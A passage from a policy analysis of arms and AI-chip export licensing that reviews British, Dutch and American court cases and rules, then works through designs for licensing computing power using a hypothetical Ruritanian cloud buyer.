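A campaign group might challenge Lind's licence for the Ruritanian network-monitoring system. If her government failed to consult Moreau's about its earlier refusal, it broke the procedure, however good her judgement was. If it did consult, a court could ask whether a reasonable official with that file could have estimated a 15% chance that state security would gain access. A reasonable official probably could have, and another could have estimated 50%, as Moreau did. A court that checks only for rationality would therefore uphold both her licence and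 his refusal. A court would have to choose between them only if it was prepared to decide for itself whether the risk was clear.

British judges have mostly considered only whether ministers' licensing decisions were rational. They have told ministers to look at certain evidence but have not defined "clear risk".

### Saudi Arabia and the missing assessment

In December 2015 the pressure group Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) sought judicial review of the British government's licences for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen. In judicial review, a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully but doesn't take the decision itself. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2017. On 20 June 2019 the Court of Appeal reversed that result on one ground in *Campaign Against Arms Trade v The Secretary of State for International Trade* (Etherton, Irwin and Singh, 2019).

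CAAT argued that officials had never decided whether past Saudi strikes breached international humanitarian law (IHL), not that they had decided wrongly. The Ministry of Defence kept a table of alleged violations, known as the Tracker, which listed 251 incidents by January 2017. For each one, officials noted the source, whether the coalition had probably carried out the strike, and whether they could identify a legitimate military target. An early version also had a box headed "IHL breach?", but nobody ever filled it in, and later versions left it out.

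The government defended this by arguing that the licensing test is about the future. It said that outsiders could seldom establish whether a particular strike was unlawful, and that officials had better evidence of Saudi intentions from training, high-level contacts and assurances. It also asked how many incidents officials would have to assess, and to what standard of proof, if they had a duty to assess past strikes.

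The judges did not answer those questions, but they held that officials had to address whether there was a historic pattern of violations. CAAT accepted that officials could not resolve every incident. The judges thought officials could resolve many, including most of the prominent ones, and that "at least the attempt had to be made". The criterion and the EU guide both directed officials to the buyer's record. The government also claimed to know more about the strikes than the UN and campaign groups did, which made it hard to argue that it could not make an assessment.

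Perhaps the most important reason, in the judges' view, was that officials who had never decided which strikes were unlawful couldn't tell whether the training and assurances were working. If unlawful strikes continued, they were not. CAAT's examples included the bombing of Abs Hospital in August 2016, which killed 19 people. The charity running the hospital regularly gave the coalition the hospital's coordinates. Saudi Arabia's investigation team, which Britain had helped to set up, reported that the aircrew had followed a legitimate target and hit it beside an unmarked building. UN experts found that the target was a civilian car carrying wounded people. Officials who accepted the Saudi account could treat the investigation as a sign of progress, but the UN account, if correct, gave them reason to doubt the investigators as well as the pilots.

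Leigh Day, CAAT's solicitors, said the court had found the decisions "irrational and therefore unlawful", so ministers had to make them again. The fault looks almost procedural, because officials had left out a step. Etherton and colleagues otherwise described the government's analysis as broadly "rigorous and robust", and accepted that officials had not wrongly discounted the evidence from the UN and campaign groups.

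The government obtained permission to appeal to the Supreme Court. According to CAAT, it dropped the appeal in July 2020, when it announced that any violations were "isolated incidents" and resumed licensing. CAAT sued again, arguing among other things that ministers had no reasonable basis for finding so few violations. The new case depended on details such as what officials meant by "possible" and "unlikely", and how many breaches one should expect in a war of this kind. The High Court dismissed it in June 2023 (Popplewell and Henshaw, 2023, *Campaign Against Arms Trade v SSIT*). CAAT reported in *Arms trade campaigners defiant after disappointing High Court judgment over Saudi Arabia* that the judges found the minister had not acted irrationally.

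Together, the two cases show that officials must examine a buyer's past but have a great deal of freedom in deciding what counts as a pattern. The narrowing in 2020 came at that second stage.

### F-35 parts and the power to set the criteria aside

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, sued in December 2023 because Britain had not suspended licences for exports to Israel. The High Court was due to hear the case in October 2024, but in September ministers suspended some licences, exempting parts for the shared F-35 programme, and much of the claim no longer applied. Mr Justice Chamberlain then saw no value in ruling on the earlier decisions, and did not let Al-Haq challenge the government's method of assessing risk. No court therefore examined why officials found no clear risk in June 2024 but changed their minds by July, or whether they could rationally judge Israel's conduct while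 leaving nearly all the alleged violations undecided.

Al-Haq's main argument against the exemption for F-35 parts was that supplying them breached the Arms Trade Treaty, the Geneva Conventions and the Genocide Convention. In their June judgment in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, Males and Steyn (2025) declined to decide whether it did. Parliament had not made the relevant provisions part of domestic law, and a British court normally interprets such a treaty only where it must to settle a point of domestic law. Al-Haq replied that the licensing criteria provided the connection to domestic law, since Criterion One rules out licences inconsistent with the Arms Trade Treaty. But officials had told the trade secretary that he could apply the criteria to F-35 parts or depart from them, and he had chosen to depart from them. The judges held that a court could not test his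 decision against guidance he had not claimed to apply.

This gives ministers an odd incentive to announce an exception rather than claim that an export passes the criteria. A court can check whether the reasoning behind such a claim is rational, but it has less to check when the minister announces an exception. The minister must still justify the exception, because English law requires public bodies to follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to. Males and Steyn thought the reason needed little scrutiny here, since the criteria themselves allowed for exceptions and the reason concerned national security.

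Even when a disputed point of international law comes before a British court, the judges may ask only whether the government's view is "tenable". Falconer's reading of "overriding risk" as a balancing test would then need to be defensible but not necessarily correct. A ruling that it is tenable would leave the next government free to switch to the threshold reading, which could be equally defensible.

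Al-Haq also challenged the reasoning behind the exemption, suggesting that Britain could simply tell the operators of the spares pool not to send British parts to Israel. The judges accepted evidence from Keith Bethell, a senior defence official, that any such change needed the agreement of the partner countries. They thought ministers had to choose between the exemption and withdrawing from the programme.

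Al-Haq's stronger objection was that ministers had considered the damage to NATO in detail without estimating how likely or how grave Israeli violations might be. The judges acknowledged that even the secret evidence contained no such estimate. They held that ministers could rationally do without one, because they could believe that no estimate would change the result. In symbols, let C be the cost of stopping the supply and H the harm to which the parts might contribute. Officials can skip estimating H if

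C > the largest plausible value of H.

To know that, however, they need at least a rough idea of how large H could be, and the judges did not require ministers to give one.

On 12 November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. In *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, Dingemans (2025) reasoned, with the agreement of the other two judges, that ministers could conclude that the need to supply the pool "would always outweigh" the risks, whatever they were. CAAT (2025) objected that this puts no upper limit on the crimes that Israel could commit with the aircraft. Lady Justice Andrews, who had considered the papers in August, described the government's position as less absolute, saying it did not claim that nothing could ever outweigh the risks of suspension. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and neither judge required ministers to say what would change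 their minds.

Al-Haq also wanted the court to consider the risk that British exports might help to maintain Israel's presence in the occupied territories. The judges refused to hear this argument because Al-Haq had not included it in its formal claim. About 14 months later, ministers adopted an occupation test of their own as government policy, although no court had considered that interpretation.

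### The Dutch order and the length of the cases

In February 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal went further than any British court. It ordered the Dutch state to stop the export and transit of F-35 parts whose final destination was Israel, and gave it seven days to comply. In 2019 judges in London had told ministers to decide again but left the outcome to them.

The order achieved less than its wording suggests, because how much trade it stopped depended on the definition of "end user". According to Males and Steyn, who relied on a British government summary from July 2024, the Dutch government removed Israel from its general licence as a direct destination, but defined the end user by where the goods are produced, in the United States, and not by where they are used. Campaigners went back to court to stop parts reaching Israel through the United States, but this time they lost, and a further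 challenge went to the Dutch Supreme Court. Males and Steyn concluded that the Netherlands had restricted indirect supply no more than Britain had. That is hard to reconcile with Thornberry's description of Dutch parts marked as not for aircraft sent to Israel, though Dutch practice may have changed in the meantime.

The British cases also took a long time, as the table shows.

| British judgment | What the court decided | Time since the claim |
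|---|---|---|
| High Court, July 2017 (Saudi Arabia) | The assessment was rational | 19 months |
| Court of Appeal, June 2019 (Saudi Arabia) | It was irrational not to attempt an assessment of past violations | 42 months |
| High Court, June 2023 (Saudi Arabia) | The new decision was rational | 31 months |
| High Court, June 2025 (F-35 parts) | The exception was rational, and the treaty arguments were not for the court | 19 months |
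| Court of Appeal, November 2025 (F-35 parts) | An appeal had no real prospect of success | 23 months |

A two-year licence granted when CAAT first sued would have expired well before CAAT won. A court can still influence later licences, but it rarely rules in time to stop the shipments that prompted the case.

### Why the American policy is harder to challenge

An American campaign group would struggle to get as far as CAAT did. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect. People harmed by the rule can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind BIS's dual-use controls, exempts the agency's work under it from both this duty to consult and the usual form of judicial review. BIS can still invite comments, as it did on its control of rented computing, but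 that rule took effect two months before the deadline for comments.

A company can still argue in court that BIS has violated the Constitution, or perhaps that it has acted wholly outside the powers Congress gave it. WilmerHale's doubts about extending chip controls to a service could develop into the second argument. A company that BIS tries to penalise can also contest the agency's interpretation of a rule, such as its claim that "for an entity" has always covered majority remote use of a data centre.

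These routes mainly help companies that think BIS is too strict. BIS won't penalise an exporter for holding a licence that BIS should have refused, so a judge would seldom consider whether officials have become too lenient. It is therefore easier to challenge a widening of the American standard in court than a narrowing.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips bound for China and certain other countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026, an early step towards enactment.

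The bill resembles the existing procedure for large arms sales, which has given Congress more information than control. To block an arms sale, both chambers must pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber. In July 2019, President Trump vetoed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. A president who had chosen to license chips for China would presumably also veto a resolution against the sale. The bill's notifications could still be useful, because members would see which applications officials approve under a policy that doesn't list reasons for refusal.

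### What members of parliament would need to see

The British Parliament's formal role is smaller, because ministers can replace the licensing criteria without a vote. Reforms could give MPs advance notice of changes to the criteria, reports on individual licences, or access to the reasons for decisions. The Tracker can be used to compare these reforms, because officials stopped asking an important question and Parliament did not notice.

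Advance notice would not have helped, since the criteria stayed the same, but it would have been more useful before ministers rewrote the criteria in 2021. A report on each Saudi licence would have shown the goods, their value and perhaps the end user, but not which questions officials asked before approving it. Such reports are better for checking how ministers classify exports, as Great Reporter did with the licences for Israeli trainer aircraft.

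Access to the government's reasons might have revealed the change. In early January 2016 Tobias Ellwood, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that in the government's judgement there was "no evidence" of a breach of humanitarian law. That month officials recorded that the Ministry of Defence had been unable to identify a legitimate military target for most of the strikes. In February an export official told the business secretary that his department was concerned about gaps in the government's knowledge, but said the Ministry of Defence could identify a valid target for most incidents. A committee with both documents could have asked which was correct, and whether anyone had assessed the strikes with no known target.

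MPs learned from the 2019 judgment that the trade department's policy had been not to assess past violations. Two weeks later, one of them asked the department why. Stuart (2019), in *Arms Trade*, answered for the government and described the clear-risk criterion as the central issue. MPs could ask such a precise question only because CAAT's lawsuit had revealed the documents.

Committee members who read secret files can't explain publicly what worries them, and officials who expect MPs to read their advice may write it more cautiously. An explanation also doesn't bind the government that gives it. Global Affairs Canada gave MPs one definition of "substantial risk" in 2021 and used another in its report for 2025, though MPs can at least compare the two and ask why they differ.

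### Deference and changes that nobody announces

Judges defer to ministers on national security partly because ministers have better information. The Supreme Court has pointed out that serving intelligence officers know an informant's record and motives and can piece together fragments of evidence, which judges are not trained to do. Its other reason for deference is that voters should be able to remove whoever makes a decision about public safety, because the public has to live with the consequences.

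Courts also have a foreign policy reason for restraint in arms cases. A British court that accepted Al-Haq's reading of the Geneva Conventions would have implicitly criticised the other F-35 partners, which are bound by the same treaties. It would also have had to apply that reading to a war already before the International Court of Justice.

GLAN, a legal campaign group that supported Al-Haq, argues in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* that such deference leaves an "accountability gap". The democratic argument for deference depends on voters and MPs knowing what ministers have done. They knew about the F-35 exception, because ministers announced it and defended it before a committee. But nobody announced that officials would stop assessing Saudi violations, and Etherton and colleagues found no document explaining that decision, even in the secret evidence. Deference is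 therefore much easier to justify for the F-35 exception than for the Saudi decision, although the exception had the larger effect on the criteria.

The 2019 judgment suggests that courts can leave the estimate of risk to ministers while requiring officials to answer the questions on which it depends. The judges restated the principle that the wider a minister's discretion, the more important it is for the minister to have all the relevant material. An open-ended test therefore gives courts reason to examine the decision-making process more closely, even if it also gives them reason to defer to the minister's conclusion.

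Courts can examine secret evidence without releasing it by holding closed hearings, where security-cleared lawyers called special advocates argue on behalf of the excluded claimant. The secret evidence can help the claimant. In 2019 it suggested that officials had changed their position in early 2016. It also contained examples of officials routinely assessing past violations in similar contexts, which weakened the claim that they could not do so for Yemen.

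The public cannot read the reasoning, however. The Court of Appeal's *R CAAT v SSIT Press Summary* (2019) refers to a separate closed judgment on national security, in which the judges discussed the October 2016 funeral bombing in Sana'a and the British response to it. The UN counted 132 dead, and British officials had recorded before the strike that the risk was not clear. MPs and exporters cannot learn from the open judgment how the court thought such an attack should affect the next assessment.

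## Designing a licence for computing power

Courts can make officials answer the right questions about a buyer, but they seldom decide for themselves whether a risk is clear. A government that wants a stable standard therefore has to use the licence itself to keep it stable. For computing power, the most detailed precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

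### Tiers, caps and approved data centres

In the rule, BIS (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and set the review policy by country.

| Buyer's country | Review policy |
|---|---|
| 18 listed allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Presumption of approval, with many sales exempt from licensing |
| Most other countries | Presumption of approval until the country's total reached 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, then denial |
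| Macau and countries under American arms embargoes, including China | Presumption of denial |

The cap came to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A government could double it by giving the United States security assurances. Any buyer outside the embargoed group could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

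Companies that wanted more computing power could apply for approved status for their data centres. An approved company could hold 633 million TPP in one country at the start of 2025 and about 5.1 billion by 2027, more than six times that country's cap. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that an approved company's chips would not have counted against the cap. The cap therefore limited companies without approval far more than it limited countries.

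ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that the countries concerned and chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD strongly opposed the tiers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told senators that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. Only ten EU members were on the list of allies, and the European Commission objected to "second-tier status" for the others. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued that the rule would divide the world in two and might have the opposite of its intended effect.

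Most of these complaints were about sorting buyers by country. A country tier is easy to apply because anyone can look up where a company has its headquarters, but this one grouped a Polish hospital with a Saudi security ministry.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed it on 19 November 2026. Nobody therefore knows whether the caps would have worked or whether buyers would have turned to China. The administration planned instead to negotiate access with each country, according to Capacity's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. That moves the judgement from licensing officials to negotiators, who may seek terms unrelated to whether anyone will misuse the chips. For example, licences for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required a dollar of investment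 in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

### Chips, clusters or rented access

The designer first decides what the licence covers. Chips are the easiest to control because customs officers can count them at the border. But a licence that covers only their delivery does not control who uses them afterwards.

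A licence for clusters comes closer to what matters for national security, since training a large AI model takes many chips working together, but a cluster's boundaries are harder to define. The November 2026 rule treats linked sites as one, and sites that replicate data as a unified whole can count as linked, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator could keep two sites separate until the chips arrive and link them later. An official who wanted to refuse a licence could call two sites linked because each stores the other's backups.

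Rented access is closest to the misuse, but the chip supplier isn't a party to the rental contract, and the company that provides the access may be in another country. The November rule therefore attaches duties to the chips, and they bind the data centre even after delivery. According to National Law Review, a supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient about these duties.

A designer can build on that arrangement by licensing the chips and attaching conditions on who may access them. The exporting government then has physical goods it can withhold, and the operator knows from the start which customers could put its next delivery at risk.

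### Facts that trigger a review

A fixed trigger works only if the people who apply it can measure the fact it depends on. American officials learned this when regulating chip factories, which make chips that other companies design. In a separate rule, BIS (2025) explained that designers could understate a chip's performance and that contracts could stop a factory from analysing the design. BIS had told factories to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but then found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

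BIS responded by relying more on facts that factories can check, such as the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. It also presumed certain chips were restricted unless a trusted designer or packaging company was involved. Giving officials discretion over every suspicious order would have been more flexible, but it would have depended on someone reporting those orders to them.

Order size is easy to measure but easy to manipulate. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders counted everything that one parent company received from all suppliers, so a buyer gained nothing by using several subsidiaries or exporters. Ten companies with separate owners could still have imported a total of 269 million TPP, about 17,000 H100s. The allowance also restarted each January, so a buyer could have imported 1,700 chips in December and 1,700 more a few weeks later. A limit over any 12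 consecutive months would have prevented that.

Using several size bands instead of one threshold reduces the reward for keeping an order just below the limit. A draft that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 would have given fast approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Medium-sized orders would have needed advance authorisation and the buyer's consent to on-site inspections. At 200,000 chips for one organisation in one country, governments would have had to exchange security assurances. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the draft never got beyond an early stage, so the design is untested.

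Thresholds also have to suit the harm. The November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, makes sense as a limit on training powerful models. It is much less suited to preventing repression, because a police force could search intercepted messages or match faces with far fewer chips. For that risk, whether any security body will use the chips is a better test than how many it will use. A fixed trigger can apply this test too, although someone must then decide what counts as a security body.

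### The presumption and the factors

The designer also has to decide what the starting presumption depends on. The Diffusion Rule tied it mostly to the buyer's country, which the buyer can't change. A designer could instead base it on something the buyer controls. For example, officials could presume approval for a cloud company that identifies its large customers and denial for one that doesn't. Buyers could evade this rule by using front companies, so the government would still have to check some of the names. If officials instead chose the presumption for each application, they could allow for a hospital's duty of confidentiality, but a later official could accept the same excuse from anyone.

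For the five countries that BIS added to its licensing requirements in November, American officials have said they will consider each country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS, according to Katten. Both factors concern the government, not the company that wants the chips. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS also gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five. A government that wanted to leave the list would therefore not know what to fix.

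The Diffusion Rule had one factor closer to the repression criteria. A company seeking approved status needed a "credible plan to or demonstrated track record of respecting human rights", so a company with a bad record could qualify with a credible plan. Once approved, it was responsible for ensuring that nobody used the chips for activities that enable censorship, unlawful surveillance or other abuses. That duty was nearly impossible to meet in full, so BIS would have had wide discretion both to approve companies and to find them in breach later.

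For a licence that covers cloud companies, the useful factors would be more specific:

- which security bodies will have access, and to how much computing power
- whether those bodies have misused similar technology
- whether the operator can tell which of its customers' staff are using the chips
- whether it can cut off one customer without harming the others
- how much of its income comes from the security bodies it would have to police

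Officials would still have to weigh these factors, and two careful officials could weigh them differently. The list makes the disagreement easier to find because each official has to give an answer on every factor.

### Conditions and customer checks

Approved data centres would have had to meet detailed conditions. BIS required an outside assessor to certify their security every year, banned windows in server areas, and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes. Fixed conditions like these let a company know when it has complied. For companies from the allied countries, BIS promised not to add any others before granting approval. Companies from elsewhere could face extra requirements depending on the risks in their location, which BIS did not list.

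The conditions were better at preventing chip theft than at preventing the data centre's customers from harming people. BIS required approved companies in the second group, but not the first, to list their current customers twice a year. An American cloud company could therefore have rented chips to a foreign interior ministry without naming it in these reports, though the ban on enabling abuses would still have applied.

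Cloud providers can check a good deal about a customer. Katten advises them to find out who ultimately owns it, get a statement of how it will use the chips, forbid resale, and keep the right to audit and suspend the customer. They should also add up each customer group's computing power across linked sites.

These checks have technical limits. A provider can see which account is using which chips and for how long. If the customer encrypts its data and brings its own software, the provider may not know whether the customer is translating court records or sorting dissidents' messages. If the customer rents the chips through a reseller, the provider cannot even see who the customer is. Closer monitoring would reveal more, but would also expose the data of hospitals and banks to the provider, which might then learn secrets that its own government wanted.

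The time needed for checks depends more on the number of customers than on the number of chips. Suppose a provider has 2,000 customers and a proper ownership check takes six hours. Checking them all would take 12,000 hours, or about a year's work for seven people. If only 60 customers rent more than 50 chips each, checking those would take 360 hours. A size limit would therefore make the duty manageable, but a security service could avoid checks by renting 49 chips through each of several companies. The provider could reduce that problem by also checking every government customer and a random sample of the other customers below the limit.

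### Checking location and use after delivery

BIS asked applicants outside the allied countries how they would verify that chips had not left the approved country, and gave response times from nearby secure servers as an example. The method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance is at most

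d = (200 × t) ÷ 2 = 100t kilometres.

A reply within three milliseconds proves that the responding device is no more than 300 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because congestion or an indirect cable route can delay a message from a nearby device. An operator can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. If a chip is 200 kilometres from the server and the network doubles the ideal travel time, the reply takes four milliseconds and shows only that the chip is within 400 kilometres, an area that may include a neighbouring country. Using several servers in different places narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

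The test locates whatever device answers. If someone can copy the chip's secret key to an ordinary computer, that computer can answer from Ruritania while the chip works elsewhere. The method therefore needs a key that cannot be copied out of the chip, and protecting that key may cost more than sending the messages.

Investigating silent chips is a further expense. If 1% of 5,000 chips fail or go offline in a month, somebody must look into 50 cases. A fixed rule could treat any chip that has been silent for 30 days as missing, but that would punish operators for breakdowns. Officials with discretion could accept reasonable explanations, though they might become too lenient over time.

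Inspectors can check the same thing in person without examining every chip. Suppose 250 of 5,000 chips, or 5%, have gone. If an inspector picks 59 serial numbers at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is about

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%.

The inspector has to choose which serial numbers to check on the day of the visit, or the operator will know in advance and make sure that those chips are there. Reported losses also need checking. Under the Diffusion Rule, chips that an approved company had lost or resold stopped counting towards its allowance, so a dishonest company could have resold chips and then bought replacements within its allowance. The company had to report such losses, but BIS would have needed its own evidence to tell a failed chip from a smuggled one.

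None of these methods shows who is using a chip. Checks on use depend on the operator's account records, so the conditions of a licence for a repressive destination should deal mainly with those records.

### Grounds for suspension

Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS could revoke a company's approved status if the company broke its conditions, but did not commit to doing so. This discretion let officials be lenient after a small mistake, but it also let them overlook a serious breach by a company whose government they wanted to please. BIS could also withdraw approval if either government ended the agreement between them, even if the company had done nothing wrong.

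A licence could remove officials' discretion by automatically stopping all further deliveries if the operator misses two monthly usage logs in a row. But a dishonest operator would respond by sending false logs, and a software fault might stop a delivery to an honest one. A compromise is to make the pause automatic but require officials to decide within 30 days whether to end it or suspend the licence, and to give reasons.

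Staged delivery gives the threat of suspension more force. If the supplier delivers 5,000 chips in batches of 1,000 every three months, the operator has a reason to keep its promises for at least a year. But this also raises costs for honest buyers, who have to run a half-empty building while they wait.

### Keeping a reading stable

Good terms can still change meaning when a new minister reads them. Seven devices might prevent this, or at least make it visible.

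Published factors are the most familiar way to limit discretion. The EU's guide for officials lists many, but it still allows Lind and Moreau to decide the same application in opposite ways. A form that required an answer on each factor would help, as long as officials could not leave a box empty. British officials had such a box for violations by the Saudi-led coalition, but they never filled it in and then removed it.

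EU governments already give one another written reasons when they refuse a licence, through denial notices, but not when they approve one. A licence for computing power could instead require written reasons for every approval that gives a security body access. Commercial secrecy would prevent full publication of these reasons, but a parliamentary committee or an auditor could read them.

Mandatory refusal has a mixed record. Canada's duty to refuse depends on the minister's own finding. Switzerland's ban on arms for countries at war left less to judgement, and although it did not last, the change was public. Mandatory refusal works best if someone other than the minister, such as a court or a UN body, makes the finding.

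American practice most clearly lacks advance notice of reinterpretation. BIS gave no notice of its reading of "for an entity" and said that this reading had always applied. Mayer Brown (2026) describes a similar case, in which a Commerce Department letter treated remote access to an AI model as a controlled release. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had taken the opposite approach to cloud software and were still on the BIS website.

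A control can also weaken when the agency responsible doesn't say whether it still applies. After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, the agency took more than a year to confirm that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that, in the meantime, subsidiaries of Chinese companies in places such as Malaysia may have bought Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences.

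A notice clause could limit a new interpretation of the risk standard to shipments made at least 60 days after publication. Buyers would use those 60 days to stock up, so the government would need an exception for emergencies, which ministers would be tempted to overuse. BIS has varied the period for past rules, giving companies 120 days to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule but only about two weeks for the rule on chip factories.

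Expiry dates are common on licences but are less useful than they seem. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have cut the usual American licence period for these chips from four years to one. Officials have to consider new facts when a short licence comes up for renewal, but they can also reinterpret the risk standard sooner. An expiry date would be more useful on exceptions to the licensing criteria. The Swiss government proposed a time-limited power to depart from its arms export criteria, but parliament chose a broader, lasting change instead.

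Governments have used independent assessors mainly for technical questions. American laboratories test the chips that BIS may license for China, and outside assessors would have certified the security of approved data centres. Neither task involves judging whether a buyer is dangerous. An audit of old files could test how well officials make that judgement, but it would expose government secrets to more people.

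Public statistics work better for computing power than for most exports, because TPP gives officials a common unit. BIS set up a public dashboard to compare each country's cap with the TPP it had licensed there. BIS last updated it on 15 January 2025, two days after announcing the rule, so nobody learned whether it would have been useful. Malaysia may soon produce its own figures. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Such statistics have limits. British licensing figures include the number of licences officials refused, but not which arguments they rejected. Figures on how much licensed computing power security bodies can use would be more relevant.

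### An application for 5,000 accelerators

Suppose Ruritania's largest cloud company wants to buy 5,000 accelerators, chips for AI work, each as powerful as an H100. The supplier is in a country that applies a repression test. The order comes to

5,000 × 15,800 = 79 million TPP.

Banks, hospitals and a university would rent most of the chips, and Ruritania's interior ministry would rent 400. Lind and Moreau assessed the record of the ministry's state security directorate, including the detentions that the UN human rights office documented.

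The company could apply in three ways. In the first version, it has signed a contract with the ministry as a whole and agreed not to record which directorate uses the chips. Officials put the chance that state security will use them at 60%, and the chance that it would then misuse them at 40%, so the overall chance is

60% × 40% = 24%.

In the second version, the company openly names state security as the customer and translation as the purpose. Access is then certain, and the chance of misuse is 40%. In the third, only the cybercrime directorate may use the chips, and an outside auditor receives a log of every account. Officials lower the probability of access by state security to 30%, so the overall chance of misuse is 12%. For simplicity, the example assumes that nobody else in Ruritania would misuse the chips.

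The exporting government could have one of three licences:

- **Clear risk.** Officials refuse if the chance of misuse reaches whatever level the minister regards as clear.
- **Threshold.** Officials approve unless the order would take Ruritania above 790 million TPP. It has 200 million so far.
- **Hybrid.** Officials must refuse if the applicant won't identify every security unit that will use the chips, or if a court or UN body has documented repression by one of those units in the past ten years. Otherwise they apply the clear-risk test.

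A strict minister considers a risk clear at a 10% chance, a moderate one at 20% and a lenient one at 50%. The threshold licence always leads to approval. The other two licences give these results:

| Application and chance of misuse | Licence | Strict minister | Moderate minister | Lenient minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users hidden, 24% | Clear risk | Refuse | Refuse | Grant |
| Users hidden, 24% | Hybrid | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
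| State security named, 40% | Clear risk | Refuse | Refuse | Grant |
| State security named, 40% | Hybrid | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cybercrime directorate only, 12% | Clear risk | Refuse | Grant | Grant |
| Cybercrime directorate only, 12% | Hybrid | Refuse | Grant | Grant |

If a lenient minister replaces the moderate one, two results change under the clear-risk licence and none under the hybrid. If a strict minister takes over, the cybercrime application fails under both. The hybrid's firm grounds for refusal therefore limit how lenient a minister can be, but not how strict. A government that also wanted to protect buyers could add a firm ground for approval, for example when an auditor has confirmed that no security body will use the chips.

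Decisions under the threshold licence are stable, but the ministry has no bearing on them. If Ruritania already had 720 million TPP, the order would take it to 799 million, above the threshold, and officials would refuse the licence. The company could then get its licence by cutting the order to 4,400 chips, and it could take the whole cut from the hospitals' share.

A lenient minister can still reinterpret a firm ground. Suppose Ruritania closes state security and moves its staff into a new "national protection office". If the minister decides that this is a different unit with no record, the second firm ground no longer applies, officials fall back on the clear-risk test, and the 40% application succeeds. The drafter can prevent this by treating any unit that takes over the old one's staff or functions as the same unit. Someone will then have to decide how many staff are enough, but that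 question is narrower than whether a risk is clear, and a court could answer it more easily.

The company could get around the hybrid too. If it already owns 2,000 older accelerators, it could move the hospitals to the new ones and rent the old ones to state security, and the logs of the licensed chips would contain no violations. The firm grounds therefore need to cover all the computing power that the company provides to security bodies. An exporting government can make that a condition of the sale, though the older chips will be harder to check.

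### If the buyer can go elsewhere

Nvidia and AMD argued that the Diffusion Rule could push countries towards Chinese technology, and the same objection applies to any licence with firm grounds for refusal. A refused buyer may find another supplier that attaches no conditions. The exporting country then loses the sale, access to the logs and the ability to threaten to stop the next delivery.

The strength of this objection depends on the alternative. Let q be the chance that the buyer finds other chips, and s how likely misuse would be with those chips compared with the refused ones. If the chance of misuse without conditions is 24%, refusal leaves a chance of

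24% × q × s.

A licence with an auditor and a restricted user leaves a 12% risk, so refusal is safer only if q × s is below one half. With q at 80% and s at 75%, refusal leaves a risk of about 14%, and the conditional licence is slightly safer. If q is 50% and s is still 75%, refusal leaves a 9% risk and is the better choice.

Chinese chips were a weak alternative for some purposes in 2025. Capacity reported users' complaints that Huawei's Ascend processors connected poorly with one another, which matters most when thousands of chips train one model. A ministry that wants to search messages might manage with a few hundred. The objection may therefore be stronger against a licence meant to prevent repression than against one meant to slow the training of powerful models. American officials have also tried to make the alternative less attractive. In May 2025 they said they would issue guidance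 that using Ascend chips anywhere would violate American export controls.

Governments have long heard the same argument about weapons, that a buyer could get them elsewhere, and if every supplier accepted it, none would ever refuse a sale. The EU and British repression criteria contain no exception for goods available elsewhere. A government may also have reason not to supply the tools of repression even if its refusal changes nothing in Ruritania.

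The hybrid at least makes some refusals easier to avoid. Under the Diffusion Rule's cap, a company could lose its licence because other buyers in its country had bought too many chips, and it could do little except seek approved status. A company refused on the hybrid's first firm ground can apply again as soon as it identifies the users. Buyers that value secrecy more than American or European chips will still leave, and some of them will have innocent reasons for wanting secrecy.

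## Designing a licence for AI models

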